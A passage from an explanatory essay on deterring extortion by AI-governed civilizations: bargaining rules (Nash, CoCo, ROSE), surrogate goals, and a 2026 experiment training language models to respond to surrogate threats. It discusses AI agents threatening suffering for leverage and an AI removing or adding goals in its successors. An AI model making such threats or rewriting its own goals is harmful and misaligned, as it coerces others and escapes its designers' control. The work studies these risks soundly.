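The policy could deter kidnappers only if they know a hostage's nationality in advance and don't expect a family or employer to pay instead. It also won't deter those who mainly want publicity or a prisoner exchange that they think they can get from someone else. A has fewer such motives, because it has no other use for the suffering minds.

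A fall in kidnappings wouldn't be enough to show that refusal protects people. If a policy halved the number of kidnappings but doubled the share of hostages who were killed, just as many hostages would die. Likewise, the number of threats of suffering that A carries out matters more than the number it makes.

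## Can resources be divided so that threats bring no advantage?

Refusal is one way to make threats unprofitable. Another is for A and B to agree on a rule for dividing resources that gives A nothing extra for being able to hurt B. Such a rule is hard to find because a threat can change the disagreement point (what each side gets without a deal) and so shift the bargain, even if A never carries it out.

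Suppose A and B can produce 10 units of something they both want by working together, and nothing by working apart. Each receives half of the output and can then transfer units to the other. Their positions are identical, so 5 each seems reasonable. Then A builds a device that can make minds suffer. Using it would leave A 1 unit worse off, and B would mind the result as much as losing 6. If they failed to reach a deal and A used the device, A would end up with −1 and B with −6.

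### Nash's two solutions

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) introduced the best-known rule for dividing gains, which selects the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If A gets *x* of the 10 units and both sides would otherwise get 0, the product is *x*(10 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 5. Once A has the device, the product is (*x* + 1)(16 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 7.5, leaving B with 2.5. The division looks even because both sides gain 8.5 over the new disagreement point, but A gets 2.5 more units than it would without the device, even though nobody uses it.

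The rule always selects a single division, as long as some agreement would benefit both sides. As *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) shows, if two divisions tied for the largest product, the one halfway between them would have a larger product.

In the 1950 version, the disagreement point is fixed in advance. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the two sides choose it. Each first picks a threat, meaning what it will do if the talks fail, and they then apply the earlier rule to the disagreement point that these threats produce. If they can pay each other, A's share is half the total plus half the gap between the two fallback payoffs:

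10/2 + (−1 − (−6))/2 = 7.5.

A therefore wants to make the gap as large as possible, even if this lowers its own fallback, and B wants the opposite.

B might doubt that A would spend a unit to use the device after the talks had failed, though Nash's model assumes that A would. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give the theory a firmer foundation and argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly. A doesn't have to mention the device. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) describe payments one side makes in response to "explicit or implicit threats".

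### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, reach the same split by breaking a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each party gets the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so whatever one gains, the other loses. The two parts add up to the original payoffs. Solving each part separately and adding the results gives the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value:

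A's share = ½ × (largest joint payoff) + ½ × (value of the difference game).

B's share is the same, except that the second term is subtracted. In the difference game, A tries to maximize its own payoff minus B's, and B tries to minimize this difference. The game is worth 0 to A without the device, but with it A can guarantee a difference of −1 + 6 = 5. The CoCo split is therefore 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 for A and 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 for B.

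Kalai and Kalai give a more innocent example, in which two hot-dog vendors can each sell at an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where they make $300 and $100. If the second vendor went to the airport instead, they would make $680 in total. The CoCo value gives $440 to the first and $240 to the second, so the first vendor pays the second $160 to leave the beach.

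*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that all the major theories in which parties choose their threats give this same result for two parties who know each other's payoffs and can pay each other. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) derives Nash's 1950 rule from a similar decomposition. Because so many theories support the CoCo value, it looks like a natural choice for civilizations that want to avoid fighting.

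But it also gives them a reason to develop ways of hurting each other. If using A's device would do *h* units of harm to B and *c* to A, A's share is 5 + (*h* − *c*)/2, so every extra unit of harm to B moves half a unit from B to A. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, gives the example of a curse that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, which earns its inventor $500. If A's device did 60 units of harm to B and 1 to A, A would get 34.5 and B −24.5. B would have to give up its half of the output and another 24.5 units of what it already owned, which is worse than never having met A. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies cooperation between agents too far apart to interact, similarly finds that bargaining from chosen threats can leave some parties worse off than if everyone had just pursued their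 own goals.

In theory, A never uses the device, but A has to build it. If A misjudges how much B cares, the talks might fail, as in the earlier model of demands. B could build an identical device to bring the difference game back to 0 and the split back to 5 each, but then there would be two devices.

### Ignoring threats that nobody would want to carry out

One possible fix is to count only what each side would want to do if the talks failed. Diffractor's post suggests using an equilibrium as the disagreement point, meaning a pair of fallback plans in which neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone. A would lose 1 unit by using the device and gain nothing, so A would leave it out of its plan, and the split would return to 5 each.

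Many games have several equilibria, however. In Chicken, each driver prefers a different one, so the drivers would first have to bargain over the fallback. With three or more parties, a rule that guarantees everyone their equilibrium payoff may also produce unstable agreements, meaning that some group could guarantee its members more by leaving. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, in some games every stable agreement leaves someone worse off than an equilibrium would.

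A reply to Diffractor's post raises the worry that parties might change their preferences before bargaining. Suppose A came to enjoy hurting B just enough to outweigh the 1 unit A loses by using the device. Using it would then be A's honest fallback plan, so a tiny change in A's preferences would make A's share jump from 5 to about 8.

### How the ROSE value works

In 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, which avoids this jump. To calculate it, first imagine that A moves first. A chooses what to do, knowing that B will respond with whatever is best for B. A can also pay B to respond differently, and only has to make up for what B gives up by doing so. The most A can extract with a given move is

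(largest total, given A's move) − (most B could get for itself, given A's move).

A picks the move that makes this as large as possible, and B gets the rest of the largest total the two could produce. In a second version of the negotiation, B moves first. The ROSE value is the average of the two results. With more than two parties, it averages over every order in which they could move, which is why it is called random-order surplus extraction.

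In the example without the device, A's best first move is to work with B. The total is then 10 and B can get 5 for itself, so A extracts 5 and B gets the other 5. The result is the same if B moves first.

Now suppose A moves first, works with B and also uses the device. A gets 5 − 1 = 4 and B gets 5 − 6 = −1, for a total of 3. A can extract 3 − (−1) = 4, which is less than the 5 it could extract without the device. The 6 units of harm lower the total and B's best payoff equally, so the harm cancels out, and the amount A can extract falls only by the 1 unit A loses by using the device. If B moves first, using the device would only make A worse off. The ROSE split is therefore still 5 each, and would be the same if the device did 60 units of harm.

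Diffractor proves more generally that the ROSE value doesn't change when parties have buttons that destroy up to some fixed amount of one another's payoffs, which they can press alongside any other move at no loss to themselves. This holds however powerful the buttons are, and even if only one party has one. A's device resembles such a button, since it does the same harm whatever B does and A can combine it with any move. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because A loses 1 unit by using the device, but the calculation above shows that this loss only makes the device less useful.

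A could still gain by becoming spiteful. If using the device were worth +1 to A instead of −1, the ROSE split would be 6 to 4, compared with 8.5 to 1.5 under the CoCo value. A's extra unit comes from how much A likes using the device, so it would be the same if B lost 60 instead of 6.

### What the ROSE value gives up

Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only rule that meets five conditions:

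- The parties achieve the largest possible total.
- A party whose payoff is larger than the other's in every outcome gets a larger share.
- Adding a fixed amount to all of a party's payoffs adds the same amount to its share.
- Adding an option that is equivalent to a random mix of existing options changes nothing.
- Gaining an option never reduces a party's share.

The ROSE value gives up the last condition, that extra options can never reduce a player's share. This condition rewards threats. Suppose A had to use the device, and B had a button that would give A 7.5 and B 2.5 instead. B would press it to avoid losing 6. Under the condition, A must still get at least 7.5 when it is also free to leave the device off. Taking away B's button changes nothing, because the two could reach the same result by cooperating and paying each other. A must therefore get at least 7.5 in the original game.

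Diffractor objects to the step in which A gains its peaceful options. B might reasonably pay to avoid a harm that A can't help causing, but refuse to pay if A could leave the device off. Extra options can also hurt the player who has them. In Chicken, for example, a driver with no steering wheel does better against a sensible opponent than a driver who can still swerve.

### Threats that depend on what B does

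The theorem covers only devices that do the same harm whatever B does. Suppose A's device instead does 6 units of harm unless B hands over its half of the output. If A moves first, B does better to hand over its 5 and be left with 0 than to keep it and be left with −1, so A gets all 10. If B moves first, they get 5 each as before. The average is 7.5 for A and 2.5 for B, which is the CoCo split.

Diffractor acknowledges this weakness, but argues that such threats bring an advantage only in proportion to what the threatener could gain from them, not the harm they would do. If B has only its 5 units to hand over, threatening 60 units of harm would get A no more than threatening 6. But a civilization may have much more to lose than its share of one project. If the device would do 60 units of harm unless B handed over 60 units, some of them from territory B already owned, A would get 35 under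 the ROSE value, slightly more than under the CoCo value.

| What A's device does | CoCo split (A, B) | ROSE split (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 6 units of harm | 7.5, 2.5 | 5, 5 |
| 60 units of harm | 34.5, −24.5 | 5, 5 |
| 6 units of harm unless B hands over 5 | 7.5, 2.5 | 7.5, 2.5 |
| 60 units of harm unless B hands over 60 | 34.5, −24.5 | 35, −25 |

This limitation is serious because the machines described earlier, which run on a timer and stop only if B surrenders, are conditional in this way. The ROSE value removes the reward for simply being able to hurt B, but not the reward for making the harm depend on B's choices. Diffractor later reported finding a different rule that provably avoids the problem, but said there was "lots of work left" to do on it and doesn't seem to have published it.

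### The baker's problem

A reader of Diffractor's proposal objected that it would ruin an honest baker. Suppose a baker has already made some bread and must either sell it to a customer or throw it away. Because the bread is otherwise worth nothing to the baker, the customer has to pay only a cent for it. The reader suggested that the baker and customer agree on a price before the baker starts work. If the ingredients cost $1, the customer would promise $1.01, or $2.02 if there was only a 50 percent chance that the customer would want the bread. This covers the baker's costs but leaves almost no profit.

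The same thing can happen to B. If all 10 units of output went to A instead of half to each, the ROSE value would give A all 10, while the CoCo value would still give each side 5. In the hot-dog example, the ROSE split is $560 to $120 instead of $440 to $240. The second vendor gains only $20 by choosing the beach over the airport, but that choice costs the first vendor $300. This leverage raises the second vendor's share much less under the ROSE value, which therefore weakens some ordinary bargaining positions as well as threats.

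Diffractor notes that under the ROSE value, no party gets more than it could have got without payments, however much it helps others, but is unsure what to make of this. The division also depends on how one describes the game. If the baker and the customer had to name the same price for a sale to go ahead, the ROSE value would split the gain equally between them. A and B would have to agree on a description of their situation before applying the rule, and each would prefer one that favored it.

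### Several answers to one dispute

If the parties can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE points, and they may disagree about which to choose. (Rivals who want to make conflict less harmful face a similar choice between safe Pareto improvements.) Diffractor suggests that they use the ROSE value again to bargain over the choice, repeating this as often as necessary. Each round should improve what they can fall back on if the next one fails, so they would soon be arguing over very little. A commenter asked what would stop a stubborn party from making threats in these later rounds. Diffractor replied that nothing can prevent the other side from being a jerk, but that one can act so that the other side doesn't gain from it. No one has yet proved that the rounds work as intended.

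All ROSE points are at least as good for both sides as tossing a coin and letting the winner choose, as long as the loser would rather accept the choice than walk away. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) uses a similar coin toss as the fallback. The winner can't choose an outcome if another would be just as good for the winner and better for the loser. If A and B had to divide 10 units this way, each would have an even chance of taking everything, but if A won, it couldn't also use the device to hurt B. This protects B only if both sides honor the coin toss.

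### Why would A accept the rule?

Once A has the original device, it gets 7.5 units under the CoCo value and 5 under the ROSE value, so it has good reason to insist on the CoCo value. If B insists on the ROSE value, A and B together are asking for 12.5 units when there are only 10, and the talks may fail, as they do when a committed threatener meets a target that never gives in.

A mathematical argument that any rational agent would choose the ROSE value might help, but nobody has found one. Diffractor proves that the ROSE value is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions when one side can act and the other can only pay. Diffractor has a similar proof for games in which both sides can act, but isn't satisfied with its assumptions. The rule also requires A and B to know each other's payoffs. Kalai and Kalai have extended the CoCo value to some games with private information, and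 Diffractor lists doing the same for the ROSE value as an open problem.

The two sides could agree on a rule more easily before either had a device. But as with norms against extortion, a civilization that doesn't care how other minds fare would gain much less from the agreement than B would.

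## How would a surrogate goal deflect a threat?

A policy of refusal works only if A believes it and adapts, and a bargaining rule works only if A accepts it. If both fail, A may still threaten B and then build the suffering minds. A surrogate goal would make that outcome less terrible by giving A something harmless to threaten instead.

Baumann explains the idea with two people. Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays him. To protect herself, Alice adopts the extra goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across, and she cares about it intensely. Bob can then get her money by threatening to make the sphere. If she refuses and he makes it, she will be horrified but still alive.

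People can't usually change what they care about in this way, though Baumann mentions a debatable parallel in how strongly some people react to the burning of flags or holy books. An AI's designers have more control over its goals. If an AI governs B, they could make it as averse to platinum spheres as it is to suffering minds, and A could then demand three galaxies by threatening to make spheres. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term a year later.

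### What changes and what stays the same

Suppose A demands three galaxies and threatens to create minds whose suffering would amount to 100 units of harm. As in one case of the earlier model of demands, B gives in 60 percent of the time, and A carries out its threat the other 40 percent. If the surrogate goal works perfectly, B responds the same way to threats to create spheres.

| Average per threat | A threatens suffering | A threatens spheres |
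|---|---|---|
| Chance that B gives in | 60% | 60% |
| Galaxies B hands over | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chance that A carries out the threat | 40% | 40% |
| Expected harm | 40 | 0 |

B loses as many galaxies as before, and A can use them to become more powerful. Baumann acknowledges that other measures would have to solve this part of the problem. But the expected harm, which matters most to someone mainly concerned with suffering, falls from 40 to 0. If A aimed only nine threats in ten at the spheres, it would still fall to 4.

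Baumann also suggests a more ambitious version, in which the AI's surrogate goal is to prevent something that B's original goals favor. If the surrogate goal were to prevent the creation of extremely happy minds, for example, A would create happy minds whenever it carried out a threat. Baumann considers this version particularly brittle. Unless the goal applied only to threats, the AI would also try to stop anyone from creating happy minds for good reasons.

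### Keeping the new goal out of the way

An AI that dreads platinum spheres might waste resources preventing them, for instance by searching B's territory for platinum or trying to ban platinum mining. Baumann therefore recommends choosing something that almost never occurs unless someone makes it on purpose. Platinum spheres of exactly the right size are already rare, and B could choose something even rarer by also specifying a temperature or by replacing the sphere with a complicated, irregular shape.

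Another solution is a dormant surrogate goal, which switches on only when someone makes a threat. B would then object only to spheres that A makes to pressure it. This prevents the waste, but B's AI needs a reliable way to recognize threats. As with any attempt to separate threats from trade, the AI must judge what A would have done if A had nothing to gain from B.

The AI could make two kinds of mistakes. If it fails to recognize a real threat against the spheres, it won't respond, and A will learn to threaten suffering instead. If it sees a threat where there is none, it may pay someone who was going to make spheres anyway. A has no reason to disguise a threat against the spheres, because B would ignore a disguised one. But a manufacturer who already makes platinum spheres for other reasons might pose as an extortionist to get paid.

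### Threats against both goals

A could threaten both to make the sphere and to build the suffering minds. Baumann points out that this can happen even if B cares more about the sphere, because A may want its threat to be as large as possible.

The surrogate goal should be separate from the original one. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could violate both goals by killing her. The surrogate goal should also have no upper limit. If B dreads larger spheres more, A can strengthen the threat by making the sphere larger. If B dreads only one particular sphere, A would have to add something else, such as suffering minds, to make the threat any stronger.

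### Making A believe it

A's choice of threat depends on what it thinks B cares about. If B only pretends to dread spheres and A believes it, A will threaten spheres and B can refuse. A knows this, so it has reason to doubt anyone who claims to have a surrogate goal. If B does dread spheres but A doesn't believe it, A will threaten suffering. B still cares about suffering as much as before, so Baumann argues that the result is no worse than if B had never changed.

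B also has to announce the change at the right time. Once B's AI dreads spheres, it has a strong reason to hide this, since anyone who finds out could use it to make threats. Baumann suggests announcing the change beforehand, or building the AI with the surrogate goal from the start. A might then verify the surrogate goal by running a faithful simulation of B's AI.

Without such a check, A has to judge B by its behavior. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this creates a conflict between being believable and avoiding waste. B's behavior would reveal its concern about suffering, but a well-designed surrogate goal barely affects what B does from day to day, and a dormant one has no effect until someone makes a threat. B could spend some resources hunting down platinum spheres to prove its sincerity, but that would use up part of what the surrogate goal was supposed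 to save.

### Being neutral towards the threatener

Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive to A. B would face more extortion if the goal made threats more attractive, but if it made them less attractive, A might punish B for adopting it, as A might punish a policy of refusing to give in.

A neutral surrogate goal would avoid both problems. Baumann suggests adopting one before trying anything that threateners would dislike, so that any punishment for those measures would fall on the surrogate.

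The problem is that the effort needed to make a platinum sphere can change. Better mining could make the spheres easy to produce, or another industry could use up all the platinum. The effort might also differ between threateners. Laws and the reactions of third parties matter too. Bob might prefer to threaten Alice with a sphere because death threats are illegal.

One option is to choose a surrogate threat that takes the same resources to carry out as the original. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. In its example, a business rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising, and the target's AI learns to care just as much about the rival burning $100. For civilizations, the equivalent might be to run the same number of computers on pointless calculations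 that nobody experiences. This would use as much energy and material as running suffering minds, although B would have to be confident about which calculations were free of experience.

Even when the two threats closely match in resources, it can be unclear how B should respond. The target of an advertising campaign can run positive advertisements to limit the damage, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Similarly, B might be able to send ships to shut down A's suffering minds. If A expected this, threatening to create the minds would be less reliable than threatening to run the pointless calculations, unless B was equally willing to send ships to stop the calculations.

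Baumann considers leaving the details open, so that B would care about whatever surrogate goal it would choose if it had worked everything out. But A can't threaten a goal that nobody has identified yet, so A might go back to threatening B's original goals. Threateners might also advise their targets on how to design surrogate goals, in return for slightly better terms.

### Several targets

A threat to create suffering can put pressure on every civilization that cares about suffering. Suppose B, C and D all care, and A demands three galaxies from each. A might gain nine galaxies by threatening to create one set of suffering minds. But if each civilization has its own surrogate goal, C and D don't care about the sphere that horrifies B, so A could get only three galaxies by threatening to make it. A would then have a good reason to go back to threatening suffering.

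If all three chose the same surrogate goal, this problem would disappear. But D might care only about the suffering of its own species. Sharing a surrogate goal with B and C would then expose it to threats that would otherwise not concern it.

Baumann's solution is to match original goals with surrogate goals so that any two civilizations' surrogates are as far apart as their original goals. Civilizations with identical concerns would have identical surrogates, and those whose concerns partly overlap would have surrogates that overlap to the same degree. They would need to agree on this matching or, if they couldn't communicate, all find the same one obvious. Each might also have a reason to depart from it. An unusual surrogate goal could attract fewer threats, while a common one could be safer if the civilizations that shared it were powerful enough to forbid threats against it. Baumann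 doesn't solve this problem and says that we would need to better understand threats among many parties.

### When only A knows its costs

If both sides knew exactly how hard each threat would be for A to carry out, B could make the surrogate a very slightly more attractive target, and A would always choose it. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) examines the case where only A knows how hard each threat would be to carry out.

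In the model, B first decides whether to give in. If it does, it loses *R* and A gains *R*. If B refuses, A decides whether to carry out the threat. If A does so, B loses *T* and A gets a payoff of *θ* (theta), which only A knows. A carries out the threat unless *θ* is negative, which happens when the resources used and the reactions of others outweigh any benefit to A's reputation. B therefore gives in if *R* is less than *T* times the probability that A would follow through. With *R* = 5 and *T* = 10, as in Clifton's payoff table, B gives in if it thinks this probability is above one half.

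With a surrogate goal, A has two payoffs to compare, *θ*ₒ for carrying out a threat against the original goal and *θ*ₛ for the surrogate. It threatens the surrogate only if *θ*ₛ is higher. If *p* is the probability that A carries out its threat, B avoids an expected loss of

*p* × *T* × (probability that *θ*ₛ is higher than *θ*ₒ).

But the surrogate also weakens B's bargaining position. Under Nash's rule for dividing gains, every unit that A saves on carrying out a threat lets it demand half a unit more from B. B's expected loss from this is

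½ × *α* × (average amount by which *θ*ₛ exceeds *θ*ₒ, counting cases where it doesn't as zero),

where *α* is a number from 0 to 1 for how credible the threat is.

Baumann's example assumes that each payoff follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and that the surrogate is better for A by *μ* on average. The table also uses the earlier figures of 40 percent and 100 units of harm, and assumes the threat is fully credible (*α* = 1).

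| Average advantage of the surrogate to A (*μ*) | Chance that A threatens the surrogate | Expected harm (40 without a surrogate) | Average extra payment by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 9.6 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 3.1 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.7 | 1.50 |

When the surrogate is equally attractive on average, A still threatens suffering half the time. B also does slightly worse, because A can pick whichever threat is easier to carry out. B has to make the surrogate much more attractive for A to choose it almost every time, and the surrogate is then no longer neutral.

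Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how much harm an executed threat would do. In every row, B gains far more than it loses if the harm is 100 units, but the extra payments exceed the harm avoided if it is only 1 unit. Threats of astronomical suffering seem much closer to the first case. But the model takes the probability of an executed threat as given, and a more attractive surrogate might also lead A to make more threats.

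Uncertainty can cause trouble even if A has no secrets. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann (2019) supposes that A can only estimate how vulnerable each goal makes B, and that both sides know how uncertain the estimates are. Vulnerability here includes how much B cares about a goal and how hard it would be for A to carry out the threat. If A mainly fears choosing a goal that B hardly cares about, it will prefer to threaten the original goal. In one version of the model, A knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly, but its estimate for the surrogate is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of 2, the surrogate's median vulnerability must be more than seven times the original's before A will choose it. A threatener that likes risk would accept a smaller difference, and might even prefer the surrogate because of the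 uncertainty. Baumann doesn't know which case is more realistic.

### Would the AI get rid of its new goal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea and rejected it in an article on the website Arbital, *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. The idea was meant to guard against both extortion and accidents, such as a cosmic ray that reverses an AI's goals and makes it seek what it should most avoid. The designers might tell the AI that the worst possible event is for someone to write a particular string of characters on a piece of paper. An AI with reversed goals would then cover the universe in harmless pieces of paper.

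Yudkowsky objects that the AI would realize anyone who might write the string would do so only because the AI dreads it. The best way to prevent the writing would then be to remove this goal from its successor. B's AI could likewise protect the universe from spheres by ceasing to care about them. Or, as Baumann notes, the same reasoning that led it to adopt the first surrogate goal could lead it to adopt a second to protect the first. It might then need a third to protect the second.

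The Arbital article considers choosing an event that would happen at least once even if nobody made threats. Giving up the goal wouldn't entirely prevent such an event, so the AI would have more reason to keep the goal. But the AI would then have to spend some effort preventing the event even when nobody was threatening it, which is the kind of interference Baumann wants to avoid. Yudkowsky prefers to leave early AI systems without any explicit description of what humans would consider worse than death. If B's AI lacked such a description, A couldn't threaten it with suffering, but the AI might also be unable to help those who suffer.

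Baumann replies that the AI could also care about keeping its modified goals. This would stop it from removing the surrogate goal or adding an endless series of new ones, though it could also stop the AI from changing its goals for a good reason nobody has thought of yet. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals. If taking threats against spheres seriously is the best policy by its original goals, it can adopt that policy and stick to it. Yudkowsky's objection therefore seems to be a problem for a carelessly designed surrogate goal, but not a reason to abandon the idea.

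### Would B take more risks?

A different objection, which Vojta Kovařík formalized in 2021, is that people might behave differently once they know that a refusal will do little damage. Kovařík's example is a merchant who sends a caravan through a forest where bandits demand a share of the goods. With a surrogate goal, the bandits could come unarmed and the caravan would treat them as if they had weapons. The merchant's payoff comes first in each cell.

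| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan gives in as before, both sides gain from the bandits leaving their weapons at home. But once the bandits are unarmed, the merchant gets 9 instead of 4 by telling the caravan to resist. If the bandits expect this and can visibly commit to bringing weapons, they will bring them, because the caravan will then give in.

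B's leaders could have the same effect without meaning to. If they choose between several AI negotiators that all dread spheres, they may start to favor the ones that refuse most often, since a refusal now leads only to spheres. A's threats against spheres would then work less well, and A would return to threatening suffering. Kovařík notes that competition could bring about the same change even if nobody chose it, because merchants with tougher caravans would make more money and others would copy them.

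Oesterheld answered that work on surrogate goals already recognizes this requirement, and that B can sometimes meet it. If an agent changes its own goals, the new goals will guide all its later decisions, including how tough to be. People could also hire lawyers to negotiate for them, under contracts that pay the lawyers as if the harmless threats were real. A client might ask the lawyer to refuse every demand, but the lawyer would lose money by doing so. The client could still cheat by hiring an aggressive lawyer in the first place.

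Kovařík agreed that advanced AI systems could more realistically make the necessary commitments than humans, and Oesterheld agreed that people who plan to use surrogate goals later might make worse decisions in the meantime. Whether Kovařík's objection applies depends on who decides how tough B will be. If B's AI decides after adopting the surrogate goal, it has no reason to gamble with spheres. If leaders who don't care about spheres keep control of the decision, the objection applies. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), similarly stresses that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

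### Would A go back to threatening suffering?

If B cares equally about spheres and suffering, and the two threats are equally hard for A to carry out, A has no reason to choose one over the other. A might keep threatening suffering out of habit.

One response is for B to reward A a little for choosing the spheres. DiGiovanni describes a policy under which B is as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally believable threat against the original goal that A would lose *α* times as much by carrying out. (This *α* is unrelated to the one in Baumann's model.) If *α* is 1.5, for example, a threat of spheres that A would lose 2 units by carrying out works as well as a threat of suffering that A would lose 3 units by carrying out. When A is sure that B will follow the policy, an *α* barely above 1 is enough. A higher *α* can compensate A for the risk that B is bluffing.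 B can do this without changing its goals, as long as it can commit to the policy.

B could instead give in less often to threats of suffering. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this option but warn that it could backfire if a threatener ignores the surrogate, perhaps through incompetence. Suppose B lowers its chance of giving in to threats of suffering from 60 to 50 percent. If A threatens suffering anyway, the expected harm rises from 40 to 50. B is still better off if A aims more than a fifth of its threats at the spheres, but worse off if A has never heard of surrogate goals.

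### When A can't check

Most of these solutions assume that A can find out what B really cares about. Civilizations in different galaxies may not be able to. B's announcement could be hundreds of millions of years old when it reaches A, and B might have lied in it or removed the surrogate goal since sending it.

Even a little doubt that B's surrogate goal is real can lead A to go back to threatening suffering. Suppose that B would give in to a credible threat of suffering 60 percent of the time. With Clifton's payoffs, A expects to gain 5 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 2.2 from such a threat. Suppose also that B gives in equally often to threats to make spheres if its surrogate goal is real, and never if it is fake. If carrying out either threat would lower A's payoff by 2, threatening spheres is as good for A only if A is certain that the goal is real. If making the spheres would lower A's payoff by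 only 1, A has to be at least 89 percent sure. Even if making them would not lower it at all, A has to be at least 73 percent sure. If A is less sure than that, B can make threatening spheres the better option only by giving in to those threats more often, which would mean losing more galaxies.

A's agents at the frontier may also have left home before anyone there knew about B's surrogate goal. If their instructions commit them to threatening suffering, they may do so regardless of what B announces. To prevent this, A's designers would have to tell the agents in advance to look for surrogate goals and target those instead. The designers would have some reason to do this, since A doesn't care about suffering and loses nothing by threatening something else that works equally well.

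Civilizations that have never met would also need to choose surrogates that others could recognize. A sphere 42.82 centimeters across is an arbitrary choice, and no other civilization uses centimeters. Wasted energy might be a more natural choice, because every civilization needs energy and wasting it resembles burning money.

A's agents at the frontier are in a better position to check whether B's envoy really holds the surrogate goal, and they might be able to tell despite the difficulties with inspection described earlier. DiGiovanni suggests that this may be easier than verifying how B would have bargained if it had never adopted the goal, though nobody has shown that it would be enough. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores commitments that others can verify only afterwards. Such commitments might suit neighbors who expect to deal with each other again, but between home planets,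 a billion years could pass before A learned that B had broken its word.

If A can't check whether B has the surrogate goal and doesn't believe B, A will threaten suffering, as it would have done anyway. B loses little by having tried, unless it has become more willing to refuse threats because it expected them to involve the spheres instead.

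## What do experiments with present AI systems show?

Researchers can test surrogate goals on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, though not on space-faring civilizations. One experiment has tested language models as targets of threats, and several others have tested whether the models make threats themselves.

### Teaching a model to mind burning money

Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experiment on surrogate goals in April 2026. They wanted a model to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to a threat to hurt its user.

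The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory. The default threat is that the company will spend money spreading damaging rumors about the restaurant. The surrogate threat is that it will burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model decides whether the target should give in. Because its answers vary, the researchers collected 20 for each scenario and counted how many favored giving in.

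Two habits of the models interfered with the test. Some seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial, since such a model already treats every threat alike. In preliminary runs, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as frequently as to the default ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models picked this up from their training text. If someone in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread, the other person probably has some reason to mind. A target that gives in to pointless threats would be very easy to exploit, because a threatener wouldn't need any way of hurting it.

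The researchers therefore told the models to give in to severe, believable threats and to ignore silly ones. These instructions made the test possible, but they also mean the experiment can't measure how often the models would give in without them.

### Four ways to do it

The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples. The researchers took answers to default threats and trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing.

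The third method split the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation:

1. Detection: the model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
2. Translation: if it does, the model rewrites the scenario with the default threat in its place.
3. Response: the model answers the rewritten scenario as it normally would.

The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned a model to do the translation.

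The steps are separate so that, in the last one, the model doesn't know the real threat was only to burn money. If it knew, it might reason that refusing wouldn't harm David, and so refuse more often. This is a small version of Kovařík's worry that a civilization with a surrogate goal would start taking more risks.

### How closely did the responses match?

A model needs to give in to the surrogate threat as often as to the default threat in each scenario, not just on average. Suppose it gives in to the default threat 60 percent of the time in two scenarios, but gives in to the surrogate threat 80 percent of the time in one and 40 percent in the other. The averages match, but in the second scenario a threatener would do better with the default threat. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore squared the difference in each scenario before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions couldn't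 cancel out.

They also subtracted the difference that chance alone would produce. If a model gives in to each threat half the time, two sets of 20 answers will still typically differ by about 16 percentage points.

Fine-tuning gave the closest match, and the three-step method did almost as well. The simple prompt did much worse with every model tested. It also changed how models responded to default threats, while the other methods barely affected those responses.

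To look for side effects, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios without threats, in which money would burn for some other reason unless the model prevented it. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house full of cash.

| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Change in behavior when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor | A little over 5% if the model reasoned in writing first, over 10% if not |
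| Fine-tuning | Closest | About 9% |
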